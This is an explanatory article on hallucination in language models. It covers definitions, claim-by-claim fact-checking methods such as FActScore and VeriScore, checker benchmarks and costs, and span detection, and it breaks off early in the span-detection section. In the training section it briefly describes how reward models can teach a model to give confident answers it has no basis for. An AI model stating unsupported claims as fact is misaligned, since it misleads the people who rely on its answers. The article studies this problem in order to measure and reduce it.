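# Detecting, explaining and reducing hallucination in question answering, summarisation and dialogue

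## What a hallucination is and what an explanation of one should do

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source. The source is the text an answer should rest on, such as a document to summarise or a set of pages fetched by a search. Language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) write fluently on almost any subject, even when they are wrong, so readers get little warning. The term entered research on text generation through machine translation, where it meant a translation that read well but had little connection to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, and people now use it for false output of every kind. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) reviews the competing definitions and finds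 that none yields an objective measure. A count of hallucinations therefore means little unless readers know what the text was compared with.

An invented example makes the choices visible. A model receives this short account of a medical trial:

> The trial enrolled 412 adults in Denmark. Weekly dosing cut relapses by 18 per cent. Two participants withdrew.

It returns this summary:

> The trial enrolled 412 adults in Denmark and cut relapses by 28 per cent. No participant withdrew. Its lead author later won a national prize.

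The summary contains five claims, a claim being a statement small enough for someone to judge it on its own.

| Claim in the summary | Matching words in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults | "412 adults" | Supported |
| It enrolled them in Denmark | "in Denmark" | Supported |
| It cut relapses by 28 per cent | "18 per cent" | Contradicted |
| No participant withdrew | "Two participants withdrew" | Contradicted |
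| Its lead author later won a national prize | None | Unverifiable |

The verdicts depend on entailment. One text entails another if someone who read the first would accept the second as true because of it. Programs that test for entailment usually classify a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the prize belongs in the third category.

### Unfaithful statements and factual errors

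The last three claims are unfaithful because each contradicts the source or cannot be verified from it. A factual error, by contrast, is a statement that is false of the world, whatever the source contains. The claim about the prize is unfaithful but may well be true. If the account of the trial had misprinted a reduction of 28 per cent as 18, a summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful but false.

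*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced another pair of labels. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from outside it. Later surveys draw a slightly different division, using "intrinsic" for whatever contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for whatever cannot be verified from it. The 28 per cent contradicts the source, so it is intrinsic under the later definition. But the number 28 appears nowhere in the source, and Maynez and colleagues classed a wrong first name ("Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith) as extrinsic because it did not appear in the document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its terms. Using "contradicted"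 and "unverifiable" instead avoids this confusion.

In the summarisation systems that Maynez and colleagues tested in 2020, content that was unfaithful to the source was usually also false. For each of 500 BBC articles, three trained annotators judged one-sentence summaries written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. More than 70 per cent of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations, those that added information not in the source, were wrong.

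That shortcut has aged badly. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models, using four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and look for evidence. One of their datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for lay readers. When the methods could consult only the paper, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models between 0.724 and 0.752. Once the methods could also search the web, the human score recovered to about its level on the other datasets. The human writers had added background that was true but absent from the paper, and a source-only check marked them down for it. (On the other four datasets the human summaries led by about 0.06 even without the web. All the checking ran on GPT-5.4, itself one of the five models under comparison, so the exact margins deserve some caution.)

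Question answering shows the opposite gap, where an answer is supported by the evidence but incorrect. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) studies a system that answers shop-management questions from company data. The study sorted 16,800 answers by whether they were correct and whether the evidence the system had found supported them. It found that 24.7 per cent were supported but incorrect, while only 0.9 per cent were correct but unsupported. Even a perfect test of faithfulness would have passed the supported but incorrect answers, which would have misled the person who asked. These figures come from one benchmark with an automatic judge, and the proportions will differ elsewhere.

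Researchers disagree about whether an unverifiable claim should count as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, hold that every definition assumes three things: a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world which the model receives, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. If the trial account is the reference world, the claim about the prize is unknown and so doesn't count as a hallucination, although it does for Maynez and colleagues. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) avoids the disagreement by keeping supported, refuted and ungrounded claims separate throughout. This seems the better practice, because a reader who relies on the summary as a record of the trial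 should learn that the account doesn't support the claim about the prize, without being told that the claim is false.

Some surveys define hallucination even more broadly. Brunello includes failures to follow instructions, as when a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital is Paris. The reply is true but is not the requested translation, and by the definition above it is a different kind of error.

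### What serves as the source, task by task

Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. What the answer should be based on depends on the task.

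In question answering without documents, the model relies on what it learned in training, and its answers are judged against facts about the world, in practice by checking an encyclopedia or a search engine. The typical error is a wrong name, date or title surrounded by confident detail. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added an account of its triumph at Cannes. The annotator changed the film to the correct one, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about Cannes. But *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so part of the deleted text was true but irrelevant. Annotators of such answers also differ in which words they mark for the same mistake, and they lack the knowledge to judge many of the claims.

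Most question answering with documents uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches passages, the program adds them to the model's input, and the model answers using them as its source. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, examined 832 wrong answers from such a system. Their automatic classifier attributed only 34 to fabricated content, such as a history of Parkinson's disease that appears nowhere in a patient's records. It attributed 178 to misinterpretation of the passages the model was given, and over half to faults in splitting or searching the documents. These counts are rough, since the classifier's choice of error type matched human labels only 40.3 per cent of the time. Brunello gives an example of misinterpretation in which the passage lists the Eiffel Tower's height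 as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and the model answers 1,083 metres. Another kind of failure is a correct answer that the source does not support. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly credits Shakespeare with *Romeo and Juliet* when its document mentions only *Hamlet*. The user cannot check that answer against the document, and next time the model's memory may be wrong.

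For summarisation, the source is the document itself, and recent models' errors tend to be small substitutions in an otherwise sound paragraph. The 28 per cent in the trial summary is one example. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked their five models to write an abstract of the team's own, then unpublished, paper and found eight errors. One summary named the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven. Two others reversed a finding.

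The source in dialogue is more scattered, since it includes the conversation so far and may also include a customer database or retrieved pages. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, report that open-ended chat systems tend to add content found in neither the input nor the knowledge source, while systems for tasks such as booking flights make errors involving incomplete or misclassified data. Keeping track of who said what is also hard. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites a finding of factual inconsistencies in 74 per cent of samples from QMSum, a collection of meeting summaries. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on the three-part definition of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, reports that the leading models almost never misreport facts they can observe directly, but still make errors in remembering earlier information and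 predicting the results of actions. Its settings are games and computer terminals, so the result applies to conversation only by analogy.

Long factual writing, such as a biography or a background report, often has no single source, and a page may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one verdict on the whole page is of little use. Liu, Gangal and colleagues recommend choosing a bounded, dated reference, such as one snapshot of Wikipedia, and judging consistency with that. Alansari and Luqman describe two causes of error that matter especially here. Models do worse on people and things that their training data rarely mention, and an early mistake can lead to later ones because the model builds each sentence on those it has already written.

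### How a language model writes and learns

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the input and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after "cut relapses by" the model gives "18" a probability of 0.7 and "28" a probability of 0.2. A program that samples tokens from these probabilities will write "28" in about one run out of five. To compute the probabilities, the model produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers, called internal activations. Some detectors use these activations instead of the finished text.

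Pre-training adjusts the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Alansari and Luqman note that this objective rewards likely continuations and contains no explicit penalty for false ones. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If people prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, training can teach the model to give definite answers even when it has no basis for them.

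### Scoring a detector

A detector is any procedure that flags or scores text for hallucination. For example, a detector might score the five claims 0.1 for the 412 adults, 0.5 for Denmark, 0.9 for the 28 per cent, 0.4 for no withdrawals and 0.8 for the prize, where a higher score means more suspect. With a threshold of 0.6, it would flag the 28 per cent and the prize.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinations, here two out of two, or 1. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags, here two out of three. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the false claim about withdrawals but also wrongly flags the claim about Denmark, so precision drops to 0.75, recall rises to 1, and F1 is 0.86. Three of the summary's five claims are hallucinations, so a detector that flagged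 every claim would have an F1 of 0.75. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims are hallucinations.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen supported claim. The example has three hallucinations and two supported claims, which make six pairs. The detector orders five of them correctly, but it scores the supported claim about Denmark higher than the hallucination about the withdrawals. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

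### Three questions an explanation may answer

A doctor reading a trial summary cannot tell from a detector's score of 0.9 what to do about the summary. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that flagging a faulty answer "changes nothing for the person reading it". An explanation might help, but "why?" can mean three different things here, and a good answer to one can be a false answer to another.

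Someone may want to know why the text is wrong, which can be explained by comparing it with the source. The summary has 28 per cent where the source has 18, and anyone can check this without knowing how the detector works. For the prize, the explanation is that nothing in the source supports or contradicts it.

Explaining why the detector flagged the text means describing what it computed. One detector may have compared the figure with the source. Another may have had the model write the summary ten times and found that the figure kept changing. A badly trained one may have learned to flag every percentage. All three flag the same words here, but the third will also flag correct percentages.

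Why the model produced the error is by far the hardest question, and it concerns the model's training, its activations and the input it received. When the automatic classifier used by Leung and colleagues called an answer wrong, human annotators agreed in 92.9 per cent of the cases they checked. Agreement fell to 57.8 per cent on which stage of the system had caused the error, even though the classifier could draw on the correct answer and the intermediate results. Identifying the stage also gives only a coarse account of the cause. Liu, Gangal and colleagues observe that the same confident falsehood can come from a wrong internal picture of the world or from training that rewards sounding sure, and the two can't be told apart from the sentence alone.

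Three properties describe how good an explanation of a detection is. Fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the detector computed. (Much of the literature calls this faithfulness, a word best kept for agreement with a source.) Plausibility is how coherent and convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Utility is how much it improves the reader's decisions.

The detector that flags every percentage shows that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. If its flag comes with the note "the source has 18 per cent", the note is plausible, and it is useful because the doctor corrects the figure. But it has no fidelity, because the detector never used the source. The note "this detector flags all percentages" has fidelity and sounds like an excuse, yet it gives the doctor good reason to check the next flag by hand. Plausibility without fidelity or utility is dangerous,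 because a fluent reason for a mistaken flag could persuade the doctor to delete the correct figure of 412 adults. Researchers therefore need to do more than ask readers whether an explanation convinces them. To test fidelity, they can change the words that the explanation names and see whether the detector's score changes. To test utility, they can compare the decisions people make with and without the explanation.

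## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each against evidence

To judge the trial summary, a reader had to split it into five claims and compare each with the source. Programs that check long answers mostly do the same, in a procedure researchers call decompose-then-verify. Given a reference text, the program splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, looks for evidence, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts. The source supports two of the trial summary's five claims, so the summary scores 2/5, or 0.4.

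### The procedure in order

That 0.4 depends on which reference the claims are checked against. The trial account doesn't mention the prize, but a web search might find a news item about it, and the same summary would then score 0.6. In summarisation and retrieval-augmented generation, the task supplies the documents. For other questions, someone has to choose the reference. Other people can reproduce results based on a dated copy of Wikipedia. The open web covers far more subjects, but it changes daily and contains unreliable pages. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines support relative to a source that the users consider reliable, and does not measure truth in general.

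A language model usually does the splitting, following written rules. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) requires the model to keep dates, quantities and negations, to separate the halves of a sentence if they could receive different verdicts, and to add nothing. These rules require splitting the summary's first sentence, because the source supports the 412 adults but contradicts the 28 per cent. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split: each claim makes at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the sentence, every person or thing named in the sentence appears in some claim, and no two claims repeat each other. The wording of the prompt also matters a good deal. Earlier systems used a different prompt for each model, and *CREDENCE* attributes a gap of up to 0.14 in its measure of split quality to the difference in prompts alone.

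Some claims still make no sense by themselves. "Its lead author later won a national prize" is useless as a search query until someone replaces "its" with the name of the trial. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, but 13 could not be understood without the surrounding text. Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the model fills in the lead author's name from memory and gets it wrong, the checker will reject a claim that was not in the summary.

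A checker can read all of a three-sentence source, but longer sources need a search to select relevant passages. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) cut Wikipedia articles into chunks and kept the ten most relevant to each claim. On the open web, the claim serves as the search query.

The checker then reads the claim and the evidence together. The judging prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* allows three labels (supported, contradicted and not enough information). It allows "supported" only when the evidence matches the claim on who or what it concerns, the relation, the value, the time, and whether it affirms or denies. Many checkers have only two labels and would give the 28 per cent and the prize the same one.

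The summary's score of 0.4 is a plain average of the verdicts. A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any claim fails. *EvoTrustRAG* uses this rule to decide whether an answer contains unsupported material. *TRUST Agents* (2026) has the model write out the logic that joins the claims. "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" is true only if every part holds, while an "either/or" sentence needs only one part to hold.

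The strict rule is more likely to reject a fully supported answer when the answer is long. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of supported claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten supported claims would pass only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of the time.

### How the split changes the score

The trial summary has the same errors however a program divides it, but its score varies widely.

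| How the program splits the summary | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The five claims used so far | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| As above, with "enrolled adults" separate from "412" and "cut relapses" separate from "28 per cent" | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |

Every sentence contains an error, so the answer gets no credit under the coarsest split. It gets credit under the finest split for "the trial cut relapses", which is true but of little use to a doctor.

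Liu, Thoma and Rettinger illustrate the same problem with a sentence stating that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore, a method described below, keeps this as one claim, so the whole claim would fail if only the year were wrong. RefChecker, which splits text into triples of subject, relation and object, turns the sentence into three claims, only one of which would fail. But one of its triples is just "France has population of 64.5 million", which can't be judged properly without the date. *TriQua* attaches the date and the exclusion to a core triple as qualifiers. The checker receives the triple and its qualifiers together, but the score counts them separately.

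These choices affect how many claims are extracted. From 200 long GPT-4 answers on subjects such as virology and business, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger extracted 5,198 claims with RefChecker and 10,686 with VeriScore. The methods differed much less on 157 biographies, where scores from all three correlated closely with scores based on human judgments (between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the method and the model running it). Biographies consist mostly of names, dates and jobs, which are easy to split into separate claims. For more abstract text, a comparison between two models means little unless the same program split both sets of answers.

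### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore made this procedure standard. Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the supported share:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines don't count.

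*FActScore* (2023) tested three systems on biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made split of each biography into short facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. The average share of facts supported was 42.5 per cent for InstructGPT, 58.3 for ChatGPT and 71.5 for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is the main argument for checking individual facts rather than whole sentences. Precision was lower for more obscure people and for facts that came later in a biography. An automatic version, in which a language model splits the text and judges each fact against retrieved passages, came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. The systems tested are long out of date, but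 the method is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version.

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether a fact has support, that every fact matters equally, and that the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet these conditions fairly well. A medical summary doesn't, because an error in the size of a treatment's effect matters more than an error in the country, but the formula counts each as one claim.

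The score also measures only precision. A biography consisting of one safe sentence can score 100 per cent. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the fixed encyclopedia with web search, rewrote pronouns and vague references, and added a measure of how much an answer says. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims. With $S$ supported claims out of $N$:

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

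With $K = 4$, the trial summary has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.44. A one-line summary, "The trial enrolled 412 adults", has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. The summary with three hallucinations therefore scores higher than the one with none. Whether that is reasonable depends on the reader, and a doctor would surely disagree. $K$ is also a matter of convention. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a subject area, so a model's score can change when someone adds another model to the comparison.

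Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both earlier methods treat every claim as checkable. Their method extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as claims that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation help to identify it. VeriScore splits the text and rewrites the claims in one step, then sends each claim to a search engine. In tests on eight kinds of long writing, human evaluators found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those of competing methods. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of writing, such as biographies, may not match its score on another.

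Later work has mostly corrected individual steps. Molecular Facts and DnDScore focus on rewriting, and try to add just enough detail to identify the right person or thing. *VeriFastScore* trains a model on VeriScore's results to do the same job faster. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rate how complex each sentence is, and so how much it would gain from splitting. *TriQua* reports that two judge models found that between 3 and 4 per cent of VeriScore's claims from the long GPT-4 answers did not follow from the original text. Some of these claims contained details that the rewriting had added.

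### Conversation

Suppose a patient has been discussing the Danish trial with an assistant and asks whether many people dropped out. The assistant replies that this is a good question, that the result looks encouraging, and that only two people did. Only the last statement is a factual claim. A program that checked all three would find evidence only for the dropout count and score the reply 1/3. VeriScore would score it 1 because it checks only verifiable claims.

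The remaining words, "only two of them did", take their verb from the patient's question, and the trial they refer to comes from an earlier turn. The splitter needs both to produce "Two participants withdrew from the Danish relapse trial", so *TriQua* gives its splitter the user's question and the preceding stretch of text. The problem also occurs outside chat. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a language model read each one without its document. About 42 per cent were ambiguous or unverifiable on their own, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

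In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from model answers about misleading social media posts. All four openly available models they tested judged claims less well when the input also included the surrounding question and answer. This result favours using the conversation to rewrite the claim, then giving the checker only the rewritten claim and the evidence. The benchmark covers only single answers, so results may differ for longer conversations.

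In dialogue, the evidence is spread across several sources, so the program must also choose which source to check each claim against. It should check "Your order left on Tuesday" against the shop's database, but "you told me you were allergic" against the earlier turns of the conversation.

### Kinds of checker

An entailment classifier is the oldest kind of checker still in common use. It reads two texts and returns a probability that the first entails the second. Such classifiers are small, need little compute and do well on short texts. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two paraphrases of a sentence was hallucinated. On 119 English examples, a classifier had an F1 of 0.90. The best language model they tried, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, averaged 0.86 and ranged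 from 0.69 to 0.94 depending on how they phrased the request. The language models did better on translation, beating the classifier in three of four language directions. These were 2024 models given no examples, so the comparison understates what a current one can do. Classifiers have difficulty with longer texts because developers trained most of them on pairs of single sentences. One remedy is to compare the claim with each sentence of the source and keep the highest score.

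Question-based comparison instead turns a claim into a question. A program generates "By how much did the trial cut relapses?" from "cut relapses by 28 per cent", answers it once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers, 28 and 18. QAFactEval (2022) is a well-known example for summarisation. The two answers show a reader where the conflict lies. However, the method can go wrong in more ways, because a badly formed question or a wrong answer to it looks the same as a hallucination.

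Small trained checkers read the whole document with the claim and return a single verdict. They differ mainly in their training data. AlignScore learned from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven existing language tasks. MiniCheck's developers showed that far fewer examples are enough if a large model writes them for the purpose. Its 7-billion-parameter version learned from 14,000 examples in the entailment dataset ANLI and 21,000 synthetic ones generated by Llama 3.1 405B. FactCG's synthetic examples require the checker to combine several facts. ClearCheck, built by Seo and colleagues, also learned from a larger model's written reasoning and can reason before it answers.

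Large general models can check claims against evidence with only a prompt and no training for the task. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of 12 language models improved, and OpenAI's o1 performed best overall. They recommend comparing any new checker with this simple method, which earlier papers had often left out.

### Scores and cost

Most comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets of documents, claims and human verdicts. The datasets cover news summaries, meetings and interviews, Wikipedia citations, and answers written with retrieved passages. A checker has to decide only whether the document supports the claim. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. In the largest dataset, RAGTruth, 92 per cent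 of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would be right 92 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang et al., 2025) compared small and large checkers on a version of LLM-AggreFact with corrected labels and on HoVer, a dataset of claims that need several pieces of evidence. It scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

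| Checker | Parameters | Training examples for checking | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | None, prompt only | 76.1 |
| o3 | Undisclosed | None, prompt only | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | None, prompt only | 86.1 |

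AlignScore had more than a hundred times as much training data as MiniCheck and scored five points lower, although it is also a much smaller model. (FaithLens, a checker that Si and colleagues trained to explain its verdicts as well, scored 86.4.)

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives a more recent ranking, but it uses the original labels and balanced accuracy, so its figures can't be compared directly with those above. In November 2026 the top five models on the public leaderboard were all "decision models", which companies began releasing that year and which answer a typed question, such as yes or no, with a probability and generate no text. The best, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45, and the fifth averaged 78.5. The GauntletScore system sends each part of a claim to two decision models, adds a general-purpose model unless both confidently find support, and counts a contradiction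 only when two of the three agree. It averaged 79.51, with a 95 per cent interval from 78.47 to 80.53, so it is level with nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, and they keep its code and the identity of its models secret, but they have published its verdict on every claim.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports a score of 77.4, two points below the current best, for a model that once led the leaderboard. The datasets may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions, all the leading systems score about 60, not far above guessing. Some of the human labels are also wrong or debatable, which limits how high any checker can score.

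The average hides a trade-off that matters more to users than a difference of a point or two. On the full benchmark, one of the decision models inside GauntletScore accepted 89 per cent of supported claims and caught 67 per cent of unsupported ones, while the combined system accepted 82 per cent and caught 77 per cent. Someone screening drug information would probably choose the combined system despite its extra false alarms, but an editor with hundreds of pages to read might prefer the single model.

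Small checkers are still cheaper to use. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimated, when GPT-4 was current, that checking the whole LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware. Si and colleagues paid $15.30 to check 1,200 examples with GPT-5.2 and about 10 cents with their own 8-billion-parameter model. At those rates, checking a ChatGPT biography from the FActScore study, which contained about 35 facts, would cost about 45 cents with GPT-5.2 and about 0.3 cents with the small model. The difference hardly matters for one medical report, but it does for a service that answers millions of questions.

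### What splitting and rewriting gain

Recent tests on short claims show little evidence that splitting improves the verdicts, even though it adds more checks. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite or split the benchmark's claims and gave the results to ten checkers. Rewriting never raised a checker's average and lowered it by at most 0.3 points. Splitting raised the average for nine of the ten, by between 0.1 and 0.5 points, and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.2.

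Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that splitting claims lowered F1 on CLEARFACTS, the set that Seo and colleagues made by correcting or removing doubtful examples from their 14 datasets. With a large Qwen3.5 model as judge, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 after splitting with *TriQua*, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, checking claims whole led by at least four points. Most of the gap came from supported claims that the strict rule for combining verdicts rejected because one fragment had failed. Liu and colleagues also read 50 of the smaller model's errors and traced them mainly to over-strict checking and to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

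Most of the claims in these tests were already short, and the evidence came with them. The results differ on longer texts. AggreFact-CNN, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. About nine in ten of the summaries are fully supported, and a faulty one typically has a single wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson report a score of 76.5 for GauntletScore on this dataset, and 67.1 for one of its decision models reading the whole summary at once. The system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the single model caught 21. Of 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, eight depended on reading one sentence at a time. AI agents made that analysis and no person checked it. With only 57 unsupported summaries, the score is also uncertain by several points. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, the same strictness made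 the system reject more supported claims. It accepted 71 per cent of them, compared with 88 per cent for the single model, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or required support for a trivial detail.

The kind of error matters as well as the length. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared judges that list an answer's claims with judges that assess the answer as a whole. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, listing the claims improved accuracy by 0.5 to 3.25 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for two of the four judge models.

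On this evidence, splitting is worth the extra work for a page of text in which one figure may be wrong. For a single sentence with its source at hand, a strong model does better checking it whole. Splitting a long answer also shows the reader which claim failed, even when the verdicts don't improve.

### Where the procedure fails

The first kind of failure is in the evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven, the annotators had found no direct contradiction and had judged from the page as a whole, often because it didn't mention the fact. One biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither Wikipedia page mentions the other. That omission is decent evidence against a leading role but much weaker evidence against a small one. In another case, Wikipedia was inconsistent about an award, and in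 three the annotators had made a mistake. Web search adds the problem of dates, since a correct statement about this year's prime minister can fail when checked against last year's article. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a model to split claims better and still finds errors that better splitting can't remove, because the search returns too little evidence or pages from the wrong date.

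Other claims must be checked against several passages at once. Suppose the trial summary had said that fewer than one participant in a hundred withdrew. This is true, since two out of 412 is about 0.5 per cent, but no single sentence of the source entails it. A checker that compares the claim with one sentence at a time will reject it. In the comparison by Si and colleagues, AlignScore, FactCG and MiniCheck all score between 73 and 75 on HoVer, and GPT-5.2 scores 83. Seo and colleagues added synthetic examples of multi-step reasoning to ClearCheck's training, and it scores 80. But FactCG's training examples also combine several facts, so such data don't guarantee success. Niwa and colleagues found that scores drop when a model must find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

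The opposite error is to accept a claim with several parts because the evidence supports some of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition* reports that this happened repeatedly when the splitter left a complex statement whole. For example, a checker may accept "The trial enrolled 412 adults in Denmark and cut relapses by 28 per cent" because almost every word matches the source, even if one detail is wrong.

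Checking an answer's claims, however carefully, doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. If the trial summary is corrected to "The trial enrolled 412 adults in Denmark and cut relapses by 18 per cent", all three of its claims are supported and it scores 1. But the doctor reading it wouldn't learn that the dose was weekly or that two people withdrew.

To find omissions, a program has to split the source (or a reference answer) into claims and look for each one in the text under test. Zhang compared this with splitting the text under test, using 200 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings. For each question, the judge models saw a complete answer and one covering only half of the readings. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 per cent of the half-answers as incomplete when it listed the claims of the answer under test, and 87 per cent when it listed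 those of the reference answer, while processing about a tenth more text. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 56 to 95 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the prompt for splitting the answer under test did not mention completeness.

Many good answers also fail the standard of completeness. When a model had written the answers, the judge working from the reference marked most of the nominally complete ones as incomplete. A summary has to leave things out, so someone must decide which omissions matter. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), specialists do this by writing and verifying a list of statements that a good answer about an office document should contain. Three models from different companies then vote on whether the answer contains each statement. They never see the document, because the specialists have already checked the list against it. This works for a fixed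 set of test questions, but no such list exists for a new document that nobody has read, so a model would have to guess which information is essential to the reader.

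## Marking the exact words that are unsupported

A doctor who learns only that the trial summary contains a hallucination still has to check all of it. Splitting the summary into claims narrows the search, but each verdict applies to a claim that a program has extracted and often reworded. The whole claim "The trial cut relapses by 28 per cent" is judged unsupported, although only the number is wrong. Span detection marks the faulty stretches of text, called spans, in the answer itself.

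Errors usually take up little of an answer, so a flag on the whole answer is hard to act on. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected almost 18,000 answers that models had written from supplied documents, and had people mark the hallucinations. The answers averaged 131 words, and the 43 per cent that contained a hallucination had about two marked spans each. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, found that hallucinated characters made up 5.4 per cent of the answers to questions and 2.9 per cent of the summaries in part of the RAGTruth test set.

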